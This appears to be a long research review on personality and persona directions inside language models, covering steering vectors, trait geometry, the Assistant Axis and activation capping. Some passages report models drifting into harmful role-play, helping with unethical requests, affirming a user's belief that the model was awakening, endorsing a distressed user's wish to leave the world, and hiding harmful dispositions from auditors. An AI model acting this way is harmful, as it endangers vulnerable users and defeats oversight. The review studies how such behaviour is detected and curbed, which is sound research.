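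A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. Six traits were natural in both models, and all six were among the seven the psychologist approved. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. Six traits drawn at random from the 17 would all be desirable about once in 1,800 draws. However, the list includes "excessive validation", "premature reassurance" and "boundary-violating", which most readers would recognize as undesirable without a psychologist's help. The match shows that the models behave roughly as a clinician would wish when asked one question at a time, but it is weaker evidence that they share a clinician's idea of how traits fit together.

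"Evil" again caused trouble because gpt-oss-20b refused to comply whenever the word appeared in its system prompt, leaving no positive examples to average. The team instead took examples from a public variant of the same model, which someone had retrained to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. The vector built from these examples also worked in the original model, where the average evil score reached 62 on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so many replies probably scored near 0 or 100. When the original model still refused, it had started to reason towards something harmful and then turned back to its policies.

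"Intractable" therefore means that the extraction failed, and the model may still have a direction for the trait. This is a problem for auditing, because a model that was disposed to do harm but refused to show it on request would also yield no vector. The auditor may not have a related model that refuses less often and could supply the vector instead.

### Sycophancy as a sum of other traits

With vectors for many traits, a researcher can ask whether some are combinations of others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose this for sycophancy, along the same lines as the two modes described earlier. They start from the six HEXACO traits and their 24 finer facets, and suggest five recipes, of which one is:

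sycophancy ≈ flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

Someone with this mixture of traits goes along with others, feels their emotions keenly and seldom questions what they say. Adding the combined vector should therefore make a model agree more often, particularly with emotional statements. Another combination, social self-esteem plus patience minus modesty, is meant to produce tactful flattery in pursuit of status. If such combinations worked as predicted, a developer could suppress status-seeking flattery without reducing ordinary agreeableness.

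The published results are preliminary and don't test the recipes. Jain and colleagues built vectors for sycophancy and the six broad traits, each from 200 pairs of contrasting texts, in four small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the cosine similarity between the sycophancy vector and each trait vector. They had no vectors for the facets, and they left the steering experiments to a fuller version of the paper.

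Jain and colleagues' results fit the recipes rather poorly. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion, which appears in only two of the five recipes, and had little or no relation to emotionality, which appears in three. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility. The team suggests that modesty makes a model more sycophantic, but in HEXACO, people low in honesty-humility flatter others to get what they want, and two of the recipes subtract one of that trait's facets. The similarities may come partly from the wording of the texts, since flattering and extraverted passages are both likely to be enthusiastic. The team plans to use more varied language for this reason.

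A stricter test would measure how much of the sycophancy vector the trait vectors can reproduce together. If the trait vectors are at right angles to each other, the share of its squared length that they reproduce is the sum of their squared cosines with it. Two traits with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 would account for only 0.25 + 0.09 = 34%, leaving 66% that they don't cover.

Even a good geometric fit wouldn't guarantee that adding the component vectors produces the behaviour. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait vectors are approximately at right angles and can be scaled and added to control a model's personality. Zeng and colleagues found more interference in Qwen3-8B, where they tested 171 pairs of generic traits by adding both vectors at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both dropped sharply in 40, including evil with sycophancy. The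 vectors in those 40 pairs were more similar on average (a cosine of 0.24) than in the pairs where both traits stayed strong (0.13). Two full-strength vectors also push the activations further than one does, and the team didn't test random vectors of the same size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to the size of the push. Combining three vectors would at least require adding them at lower strengths.

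### The case for keeping labels

Some researchers think that searching for traits without labels is the wrong approach. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT compares it to "going fishing with a big net" for a single species and then having to sort through the catch. He prefers to use bait, by which he means a method that he and three colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) described the method in an earlier version of *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

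The method trains a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns to predict a label and also learns which directions in the data matter for the prediction. It starts with activations from prompts labelled 1 if they involve the concept and 0 if they don't, and fits a flexible function f that predicts the label from the activation. At each example it then computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. Next it combines the gradients from all n examples:

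G = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

The algorithm stretches the data along the prominent directions in G, fits f again and repeats. The concept's direction is the leading eigenvector of the final G, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. PCA performs a similar calculation on the activations, which is why it returned length rather than warmth in the earlier example. A recursive feature machine given warmth labels would largely ignore length, unless the warm replies were also longer.

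The method needs few labels. According to MIT News, the team used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones to find a direction for "conspiracy theorist". UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* says the method needs fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one GPU. The labels are also easy to produce. To find a direction for the fear of marriage, for example, researchers put an instruction to impersonate someone with that fear in front of half of a list of general statements. They know which half has the instruction, so they don't have to label each statement individually. The team did this for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, experts and famous people.

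In the 2025 version, Beaglehole and colleagues compared their method with others they call unsupervised. When they steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, methods trained to predict labels did better than both PCA and the difference of two averages, and PCA produced no valid translations. For human languages, all the methods did about equally well. In another test, they steered a model to read "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton, but with the PCA direction the model read it as a basketball player for the Los Angeles Lakers. Detection results also varied by task. They were measured with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On toxic messages, the team's method scored above 0.70 in three models, while an earlier method based on PCA scored between 0.16 and 0.32. On untruthful answers, the gap was only a few hundredths.

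Both "unsupervised" steering methods start from examples labeled positive or negative. One takes the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is also how a persona vector is computed. The other, based on PCA, subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each matched pair, flips the sign of each result at random, and finds the main axis. The random flips hide which end is positive, but the labels still determine which activations are compared. The experiments therefore show that some ways of using labels work better than others. They didn't include a search through unlabeled activations, so Radhakrishnan's objection to such searches rests on the resources they require and the work of examining their results.

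The success of the labelled approach also depends on which token each concept is read from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the original procedure on the 512 concepts and found that it steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model successfully for only 49.3% of them. The procedure read each concept from one fixed formatting token at the end of the prompt. Reading from a different formatting token raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to 73%. When they instead chose, at each layer, the token that attended most strongly to the instruction, the overall rate rose to 78.2%.

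They then replaced the labels of 1 with graded labels based on how much the chosen token drew on the instruction in each prompt. An instruction to be afraid of snakes strongly affects the answer to a question about one's greatest fear but barely affects the answer to one about the colour of the sky, so the two prompts shouldn't count equally as examples. With this change and a few others, the method steered about 95% of the concepts. Hundreds of concepts that had seemed to be missing from the model, or at least impossible to steer, were present. A single GPU could extract each direction in less than a minute, or more than 1,400 in a day, but only for concepts that were already on the list.

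## The structure among hundreds of trait and character directions

A list of trait names doesn't specify how the traits relate to one another. A researcher can extract one direction for "kind" and another for "forgiving" without specifying whether kind people forgive, so any similarity between the two directions is a finding. A few hundred directions give tens of thousands of pairwise similarities, which together make up the implicit trait structure in the model's activations.

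The similarities between directions are also easier to compare than the directions themselves. A direction is a list of numbers that only makes sense inside one model, so it can't be compared directly with human ratings. But a table of which traits go together has the same rows and columns whether it comes from a model or from human raters.

### Ratings of fictional characters

Geng and colleagues took their human table from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. For example, a volunteer who knows *Harry Potter* might rate Hermione Granger on a scale from 1 (cowardly) to 100 (brave). The November 2023 release contains 77.4 million ratings from 3.4 million anonymous volunteers, covering 2,125 characters and 499 scales. Each volunteer rates only about 20 random combinations of character and scale, so the team averaged the ratings for each combination across volunteers,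 typically 26 per average.

The team discarded scales about attributes such as age, looks and occupation, and scales on which too few characters came near either end. They lost a few more because they couldn't generate enough usable scenarios or replies for the model, which left 385. They then built a table of the correlations between every pair of scales across 2,000 characters. If volunteers mostly see the same characters as kind and as forgiving, that pair has a high positive correlation. The table hardly depends on who did the rating. When the team split the raters at random and built a table from each half, the two tables correlated at 0.998. This doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because a fictional character like Severus Snape has no true level of bravery to check them against.

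For the model's table, the team used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and much the same subtraction as for persona vectors, but between opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable. Another model wrote ten scenarios per scale in which people at the two poles would act differently, without mentioning either pole. Each system prompt told the model that it was a character known for a trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. With five characters per pole and three replies per scenario, each pole had 150 replies before filtering. Each scale's direction was the difference between the two poles' average activations at layer 20. Each cell of the model's table was the correlation between two directions across their 3,584 entries.

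### How well the model's table matches the human one

The team compared the tables using the Mantel correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two tables' values across all pairs of scales. Suppose three scales form three pairs, with values of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1 in the human table and 0.5, −0.3 and 0 in the model's. The Mantel correlation is 0.99, even though the model's values are all closer to zero, because it measures only how closely the two sets of values rise and fall together.

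The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, and the Mantel correlation between the two tables was 0.765. A standard significance test would be wrong because each scale appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The team instead shuffled the scale names in the model's table many times and recalculated the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037.

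Some of the agreement comes from synonyms. A model that treats "sunny" and "cheery" alike will match people on that pair even if it captures nothing about how different traits go together. The team therefore grouped scales that had an absolute correlation of 0.8 or more in the human table, counting chains of correlated scales as one group, and dropped every pair within a group. This removed about a fifth of the pairs and lowered the Mantel correlation only to 0.708.

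The match varied across scales. The team correlated each scale's row in the human table with its row in the model's, and the median correlation was 0.80. "Empath/psychopath" reached 0.92. The lowest correlations were on scales such as "Coke/Pepsi", at 0.10, and "activist/nonpartisan", at −0.14. Most characters get middling ratings on scales like these, so the human table has little variation for a model to match.

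### What the character names contributed

The prompts raise a more serious doubt. Geng and colleagues chose the characters with the most extreme human ratings for each pole, so information from the human table entered the model's. Suppose volunteers rated one villain among both the cruellest and the greediest characters. Replies in that villain's voice would then help define both directions and make them similar, even if the model itself represented no connection between cruelty and greed. Some overlap was unavoidable, because five characters at each end of 385 scales fill 3,850 places, and the team used only 877 different characters.

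To check, the team repeated the extraction twice, once with only the trait in the prompt and once with only the character. They compared the three versions on the 220 scales where all three worked.

| Prompt | Mantel correlation on 220 scales | Usable scales, out of 402 |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 | 255 |
| Character only | 0.707 | 310 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 | 385 |

The trait-only figure of 0.635 is the safest estimate of the agreement, because those prompts contain no information from the ratings. It is lower than the headline figure but still far above chance. The other prompts included character names because the model often did not fully show a nasty trait when simply told to. Trait-only prompts failed to produce the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales, while prompts with both character and trait failed on none.

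The directions also capture more than the particular characters used to build them. When the team built a separate direction from each pair of opposite characters, two directions for the same scale had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different scales. The pairs shared their scenarios and trait words, which probably accounts for some of that similarity.

### The two axes of 1968

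Connor (2024) explains in *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pic* that Asch chose to test "warm" and "cold" on intuition, so his experiments could not rule out other equally important dimensions. To address this, Rosenberg and colleagues gave people a long list of traits and asked them to group those that tend to go together. They then used multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from a table of distances. Traits that many people sorted together land close to each other on the map, and traits that few people combined land far apart.

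The social and intellectual axes of the resulting map each ran from good to bad. Sutherland (2019) compares them to the dimensions of warmth and competence that other psychologists found in stereotypes of social groups, and to the two main dimensions of people's first impressions of faces.

When Geng and colleagues ran principal component analysis on their 385 directions, the first component explained 37% of the variance and the second 22%. No other component reached 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable/ignorant, vague/precise and diligent/lazy had the largest loadings on the first component, and warm/cold, forgiving/vengeful and grumpy/cheery had the largest on the second. These components look very much like Rosenberg's intellectual and social axes, which the researchers hadn't built into the method. However, the team identified the components by reading the scales with the largest loadings,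 so the resemblance depends on interpretation. They didn't calculate how closely the positions of individual traits agree with the 1968 map.

The two axes also miss a good deal of the structure. Removing the first component from every direction still left a Mantel correlation of 0.614, and it took 21 components to explain 90% of the variance. The participation ratio, which divides the squared sum of the components' variances by the sum of their squares, was 5.2 for the 385 directions. Five equal components would give 5, and one dominant component would give a number near 1.

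### Reading a character's personality from dialogue

To test whether directions extracted from replies to invented scenarios also work on other text, the team collected quoted lines from 256 characters not used in the extraction, each with at least 300 words of dialogue. They fed the lines to the same model, averaged the layer-20 activations and correlated the average with each of the 385 directions. This gave a personality profile for each character, which they compared with the profile from the human ratings.

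Across all 385 scales, the median correlation was 0.328, which corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in a character's ratings. The correlation was positive for 95% of characters. On the 195 scales where the two tables had agreed best, the median was 0.403, and the correlation for Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* was 0.77. Quoted lines seldom contain trait words, so the model was using more than vocabulary.

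The significance test was also weaker than it looks, because it didn't test whether the model could tell characters apart. The team shuffled the traits, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real median. But if volunteers rate most fictional characters as brave and interesting, and the model gives nearly all dialogue that same profile, the correlations would be positive even if the model couldn't distinguish one character from another. Shuffling the traits would still destroy those correlations. A stricter test would compare each character's dialogue with other characters' ratings. The model may also have recognized some characters, since its training data probably included text about Michael Corleone and may have included some of his lines.

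The failures suggest that recognition isn't the whole explanation. Aladdin is also famous, but the method rated him studious and disciplined because of his clever talk, while people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. It rated Little John as cold because of his blunt lines, though readers think of him as a warm companion. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method measures how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like. A chatbot's good manners could presumably mislead the method in the same way.

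All of these results come from one small model, and the team didn't steer with the directions to see whether the model uses this arrangement when it writes.

### Directions for whole characters

Lu and colleagues applied similar methods to characters instead of traits. For each of their 275 roles, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the replies in which Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B played that role. If a model sometimes dropped its identity as an AI and sometimes kept it, they averaged the two kinds of reply separately, so one role could yield a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. They then ran principal component analysis on the vectors.

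In every model, the first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants towards the other. To compare models with different activations, the team measured how similar each role was to the first component in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. Every pair correlated above 0.92. The models agreed less on the second component. Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, with hive and swarm at one end and teenager and procrastinator at the other, but Gemma correlated with them at less than 0.61. Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to the other two models'.

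The team then located the default Assistant, meaning the model with no role or with an instruction to respond as itself, on these components. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, its average activation lay 0.03 from one end of the first component. It was closer to the middle on the next nine, at 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end. The first component therefore seems to measure closeness to the Assistant.

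Part of this result may come from how the team sorted the replies. Qwen produced 463 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed two. For these roles, one vector averages the replies in which the model still identified as an AI, and the other averages those in which it didn't. The two vectors differ largely in how much of the Assistant remains, so the sorting adds variation along that axis before the analysis begins.

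In ordinary chatbot replies, these components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The team suspects that much of the rest has to do with subject matter and syntax.

### Why the team preferred a contrast vector

For most experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with the Assistant Axis, a contrast vector between the default Assistant and the fully played roles. In the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models, so the two directions are related but not interchangeable.

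Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, shows why the researchers preferred the contrast vector. In that model, the default Assistant didn't sit at either end of the first component. The contrast vector avoids this problem because it points towards the Assistant by construction, but it needs a label, since someone has to state which replies came from the default Assistant. Labelling takes almost no effort here because the researchers wrote the prompts.

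Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. The team chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as economist and debugger, which the models usually play while still identifying as an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. When steered further, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to go along with prompts that ask them to play a character who will help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

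Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the team also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls too low:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis with length 1, h·v is the projection and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 3. An activation of (1, 4) has a projection of 1, so the formula changes the activation to (3, 4). An activation of (5, 4) stays the same because its projection, 5, is already above τ. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of projections over a large mix of role-play and Assistant replies, and capped several neighbouring layers at once.

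Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the work. The team used these same tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Capping along the first component reduced harmful replies less than capping along the contrast vector did.

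### Drift during conversations

The team also used the axis to track models through long conversations. A second language model played the user, with an invented background and a subject to discuss, for up to 15 turns. The team ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. In coding help, the models stayed near the Assistant throughout. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, they moved steadily away from it, whichever of three models played the user.

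A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on drift that builds up over the conversation. The content of a user's message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the axis, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.53 and 0.77, but it predicted little of the change from the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. Models moved away from the Assistant's range when users disclosed something painful or pressed them about their inner lives, and returned when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and helped with several unethical requests. After a few ordinary questions about research and trading, it was back in the Assistant's range, and in half of the reruns it refused the next harmful request.

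In one conversation, Qwen's replies lost their early caution as a simulated user became convinced that the model was awakening. One reply read, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, the replies were more measured, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress.

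Distance from the Assistant is still a poor measure of bad character. The team gave Qwen a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. Qwen's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful replies, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were rarely harmful, but the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and only the demon was especially likely to comply. A developer could use the axis as a warning that a model has left its usual role, but would need other directions to identify the new one.

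### The axis before assistant training

Developers make an assistant out of a base model, which has only learned to continue text. To see whether the axes already exist in the base model, Lu and colleagues fed the base version of Gemma the replies that the finished version had written and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished version. High similarity was easier to get because both versions read identical text. The test shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters in much the same way, but not that it would have written similar replies.

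Steering gave more direct evidence. The team took the Assistant Axis from two finished models, added it to the corresponding base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. It also produced more friendly and helpful traits in completions about the speaker's personality. Anthropic suggests the Assistant may have inherited some of its character from these human professions.

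### Why the studies find different first axes

Geng and colleagues found that the first principal component was intellect and the second was warmth, while Lu and colleagues found that the first was closeness to the Assistant. These results don't conflict, because principal components depend on which directions are analyzed as well as on the model.

Suppose a trait list has six words about competence and four about warmth. Each group has its own axis, with half its words at +1 and half at −1. Competence then accounts for 60% of the variance and ranks first. If the researcher adds four more warmth words, split the same way, warmth has eight of the fourteen words and ranks first with 57% of the variance, even though the model hasn't changed.

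Lu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on the same three models with 240 traits in place of the roles. The first component ran from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, mercurial and bitter. They called it "regulated" to "reactive" in Gemma and Qwen, and "agreeable" to "antagonistic" in Llama. The traits at the calm end sound like those of a good assistant, which the team takes as support for its reading of the role axis. But the trait axis separated steady temperaments from volatile ones, which is a different distinction from the role axis's split between consultants and ghosts. Traits that sound intellectual or warm became prominent only in the second and third components.

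Subtraction also matters. Geng's team had the model play a fictional character at both ends of every scale, then subtracted one average from the other. This cancels anything that role-play adds equally to both ends, so an axis from Assistant to role-player could hardly have appeared, however important it is in the model. Lu's role vectors are averages over one character's replies, so they keep what role-play adds. The teams also used different models and layers, which may explain some of the remaining differences.

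Calling any of these "the main axis of personality" in a language model would therefore be a mistake. The similarity between two particular directions is a more robust result because it doesn't change when a researcher adds other traits to the list.

### Structure in changes to the weights

Both studies got their directions by asking a model to play a role, while another project trained the traits into a model. The fullest account of that project is *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft blog post dated 8 September 2026 and written while some experiments were still running. The researchers trained 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, one per adjective. A hundred of the adjectives come from a standard list of Big Five markers, with 20 for each trait that cover both of its poles. The other 34 come from a wider dictionary of personality words.

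For each adjective, a teacher model wrote a description of the character and then pairs of replies to the same 445 prompts, with one reply showing the trait and the other its opposite. Training raised the probability of the reply that showed the trait relative to the other. The researchers calculated the similarity between the weight changes of each pair of adapters and ran a factor analysis on these similarities, using a rotation that allows factors to correlate. They chose five factors and compared them with the Big Five using Tucker's congruence coefficient.

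| Factor | Closest Big Five trait | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.41 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 0.68 |

None of the five factors comes near the 0.85 that usually counts as a fair match with a Big Five trait. Extraversion and emotional stability fit especially loosely. Their two factors separate fearful withdrawal from general arousal, rather than introversion from anxiety, which looks like a rotation of the same two axes. The number of factors is also partly a choice, because parallel analysis requires a sample size and a table of similarities between weight changes has no obvious one. *Factor analysis of the null arms*, the project's working notes, reports that the method keeps 5 factors for an assumed 150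 observations, 9 for 1,528 and 14 for 20,000.

The arrangement was much more reproducible than the individual directions. The researchers retrained 40 adapters from different random starting points. The original and retrained adapters for the same trait had a cosine similarity of only 0.018, because LoRA confines each run's changes to a small random part of the space that barely overlaps with another run's. But every retrained adapter was closer to its original than to any of the other 133. The two tables of similarities correlated at more than 0.99.

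### Two controls for the adapters

Factor analysis often finds some structure whether or not it is meaningful, so the researchers trained two further sets of 100 adapters as controls, described in *The null control arms*. For the shuffled set, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs, so that a "warm" adapter was trained equally to be warm and to be cold. For the permuted set, they left the pairs intact but gave each trait name another trait's data, so the adapter named "active", for example, learned from the data for "thrifty".

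| | Real | Shuffled | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors kept, assuming 1,528 observations | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Highest congruence with a Big Five trait | 0.682 | 0.215 | 0.241 |
| Participation ratio | 25.7 | 99.0 | 24.1 |

The shuffled adapters pointed in 100 nearly unrelated directions, so training on the same prompts and text doesn't by itself create the factors. The permuted adapters had as much structure as the real ones, but that structure was unrelated to their names. When the researchers renamed each adapter after the data it had learned from, the original five factors reappeared with congruences between 0.98 and 1.00. According to the notes, this is partly because the same training run was repeated, since the renamed "thrifty" adapter used the same data and random seed as the real one.

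The project's page *Geometry* reports that 11 principal components of the real adapters stood out above the shuffled set, but none did above the permuted set. The permuted set contains the same kinds of data under different names, so it should have components just as large. Comparing the real adapters with it tests whether the names match the structure, but provides little evidence about whether the structure exists.

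Together, the controls show that consistent preferences create the structure and that the content of the data determines where each trait falls in it. Neither control used consistent preferences about something other than personality, such as layout or sentence length, so some of the structure could be typical of preference training in general. Some could also come from the teacher model, which already knew the trait words and wrote both sides of every pair.

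The researchers first trained the controls with a different objective from the real adapters and had to repeat the control experiments. The main results barely changed, but the repeated shuffled set showed slight clustering (p = 0.001) where there should have been none, and the notes contain no explanation for this.

### From weights back to activations

The researchers also gave the original model each adjective's description as a system prompt and recorded how its activations changed. The similarities among these 134 prompted directions correlated at 0.70 with those among the adapters. The researchers then rotated the traits' positions on the five factors in one space to fit their positions in the other. The fit accounted for 74% of the variation, compared with 4% when the traits were shuffled. Prompting the model to act out a trait and training it to have that trait therefore produce much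 the same arrangement. But both sets of directions came from the same descriptions, so the wording could have contributed to the match.

This project tested how its axes affected behaviour, which Geng and colleagues did not do. On a judge's scale from 1 to 7, adding the Warmth factor to the model's weights raised warmth by 1.5 points, and subtracting it lowered warmth by 2.1. Adding the Competence factor raised competence by only 0.7 points, perhaps because the unmodified model already scored high, while subtracting it lowered competence by 3.5. The factors did not act independently. Subtracting any of them also lowered conscientiousness and intellect, and when the researchers combined several axes, the results typically differed from the sum of the separate effects by about half.

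A second stage of training produced a different kind of axis, which captured a manner of speaking. The researchers trained each adapter on 12,000 transcripts of the model reflecting and conversing in character. All 134 adapters shared one direction, which accounted for 15% of each one's squared length. Whatever the trait, adding this direction to the base model changed advice such as a list of options into first-person speech about feelings. An analyst who assumed that the most widely shared direction was the most important trait would therefore have been wrong.

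The project's most ambitious idea was to use the map to find a trait with no name. The researchers found the widest empty region among the adapters, nearly 55 degrees from the nearest one, and at first read it as a disposition English has no word for. They trained adapters for three adjectives that seemed to fit, "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant", but all three landed even further from the region than the existing adapters. In the activations from prompted traits, the same method found a gap no wider than a scrambled version of the method did. Steering towards the empty region predicted the judge's scores no better than steering in a random direction, and it made the model's text incoherent.

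## Directions found by sampling or disturbing the model

Some methods start without a list of traits, unlike the map search for an unnamed trait, which started from 134 adjectives. In some of these methods, a model answers the same prompt many times and researchers analyse how the answers differ. In others, researchers disturb the model's activations or weights, with no particular trait in mind, and observe how its behaviour changes.

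### Thirty answers to one prompt

A chatbot usually words its answer differently each time, because it picks each token partly at random. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, use this variation in place of labels. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers one prompt 30 times, at a setting that makes its choice of tokens fairly varied.
2. For each answer, the researchers average the activations over the answer's tokens in the second-to-last layer.
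3. They run principal component analysis on the 30 averages and keep the top two components.
4. They steer the model in both directions along each component, which produces two exaggerated answers, called poles.
5. A model judge reads the two poles and names the main stylistic difference in one word. It also decides which pole shows more of that quality, which fixes the sign.

For example, one prompt asked for a message celebrating a project launch. The message at one pole began "Hey Team!" and the message at the other began "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The judge labeled the difference "formality".

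The method needs no trait list, opposing instructions or filter, but people wrote the 20 prompts, which asked for descriptions, dialogue, personal reflections and workplace messages. They also told the judge to name a style and ignore the subject matter, so it would have had to describe even a direction for honesty as a style.

### Matching the axes to people's requests

To test the axes, the team asked eight annotators which "magic sliders" they would want for each prompt, and they named 3.9 on average. The team compared axis labels with these requests using a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.65. In Qwen3.5-4B, the best of four models, precision (the share of axes that matched a request) was 72.8%, averaged over nine runs with different random seeds. Recall, the average share of one person's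 requests for a prompt that the axes covered, was 43.6%. The team puts the ceiling for recall at 51.7%, because two axes can match only two requests even if a person made four.

A threshold of 0.65 lets "sarcasm" match "snarkiness", which seems fair. But the result depends heavily on the threshold, as the figures for a single run show.

| Minimum similarity | Matching axes, out of 40 | Precision | Recall |
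|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 80.0% | 44.2% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 62.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.85 | 14 | 35.0% | 19.3% |
| Exact match | 10 | 25.0% | 13.8% |

Matches are also easier to get than the percentages suggest, because each prompt has about 31 targets (eight people with about four requests each), and anyone who wants to adjust a workplace message is likely to think of formality. A stricter baseline would give every prompt the same two stock labels, such as "formality" and "tone", and count the matches.

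The recall figures look less reliable than the precision figures. Recall was about 55% of precision at all 11 thresholds the team tried, but it should fall faster than precision as the threshold rises. This is because an axis counts as a match if it fits just one person's exact word, while the requests of everyone who used a different word go unmatched.

The annotators also rated how accurately each of the judge's labels described its two poles, and 75.6% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings don't show that a direction would have the same effect on other prompts, because each direction came from a single prompt and the annotators saw its effect only on that prompt.

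When the team compared the nine runs, 82.5% of the axes reappeared in the top two for the same prompt. However, the team matched axes by their labels, not their directions, so a judge that often gives the label "formality" could make unstable directions look stable.

The best evidence that the activations matter is a comparison with text alone. The team ran principal component analysis on a sentence encoder's embeddings of the 30 answers instead of the model's activations. Precision fell to 38.4%, and the labels mostly described surface features such as length and shared vocabulary. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because a direction in the encoder can't steer the model, so the judge presumably had to compare ordinary answers instead of exaggerated ones.

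### Constant traits and rare ones

Principal component analysis subtracts the average answer, which removes flattery that is equally strong in all 30 answers. Since traits are supposed to be stable, the method may remove a strong trait this way.

Rare behaviour is also hard to find. If a model does something in 1% of its answers, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 answers will show it. Even if one does, the behaviour adds little variance. If it moves an activation by a distance of 1, the variance is 0.25 when half the answers show it, but only 0.03 when one in 30 does. Catching occasional threats or lies would require far more than 30 answers, and probably a method that looks for outliers.

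A direction with high variance may not represent a trait either. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the top components mostly reflected formatting and structure, and precision dropped to 35.3%, below even the text-only baseline. The team suspects that lower components of that model capture style, but it kept only the top two and didn't check. Character may be even harder to find this way, since Lu and colleagues' persona components accounted for at most about a third of the variation in ordinary replies.

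*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses the method in a writing tool that turns the components into sliders. For the study's four shared prompts, the sliders had names such as "vividness", "urgency" and "formality", which are qualities of a text. Two others, "directness" and "enthusiasm", could also describe a person.

The study suggests that sampling can find things people would not have named. All 16 participants said the sliders controlled things they wanted to adjust, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable and liked a slider called "dissonance", saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". The earlier finding that people ask for most of the axes unprompted does not necessarily conflict with this, because it pooled the requests of eight people, and each person thinks of only a few.

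The team also asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to propose sliders for the same prompts. Eight other people judged 84% of its labels useful, compared with 81% of the labels from sampling. They judged 29% of the sampled labels both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of Luna's. The eight saw only the labels, so they couldn't tell whether the sliders worked. Participants who had used the sliders gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 for how well each one changed only what its label described.

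### Pushing on an early layer

Disturbing a model can reveal behaviour that never varies in its ordinary answers. Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner proposed a way to search for such behaviour in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), or MELBO for short. Their method adds a vector to the activations at an early layer and adjusts it until it changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up, gives the simplest version as:

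maximise ‖Δ(Rv)‖² over all v of length 1

Here v is the direction of the push, R is its size, and Δ(Rv) is the resulting change at the later layer, averaged over tokens. The method finds vectors one at a time, each at right angles to the earlier ones, without anyone specifying a behaviour.

The reasoning is that most random pushes fade as they pass through the layers. If the effect of a push lasts through ten layers or more, the model itself probably uses that direction. The direction may never be active in the available data, in which case sampling could not find it.

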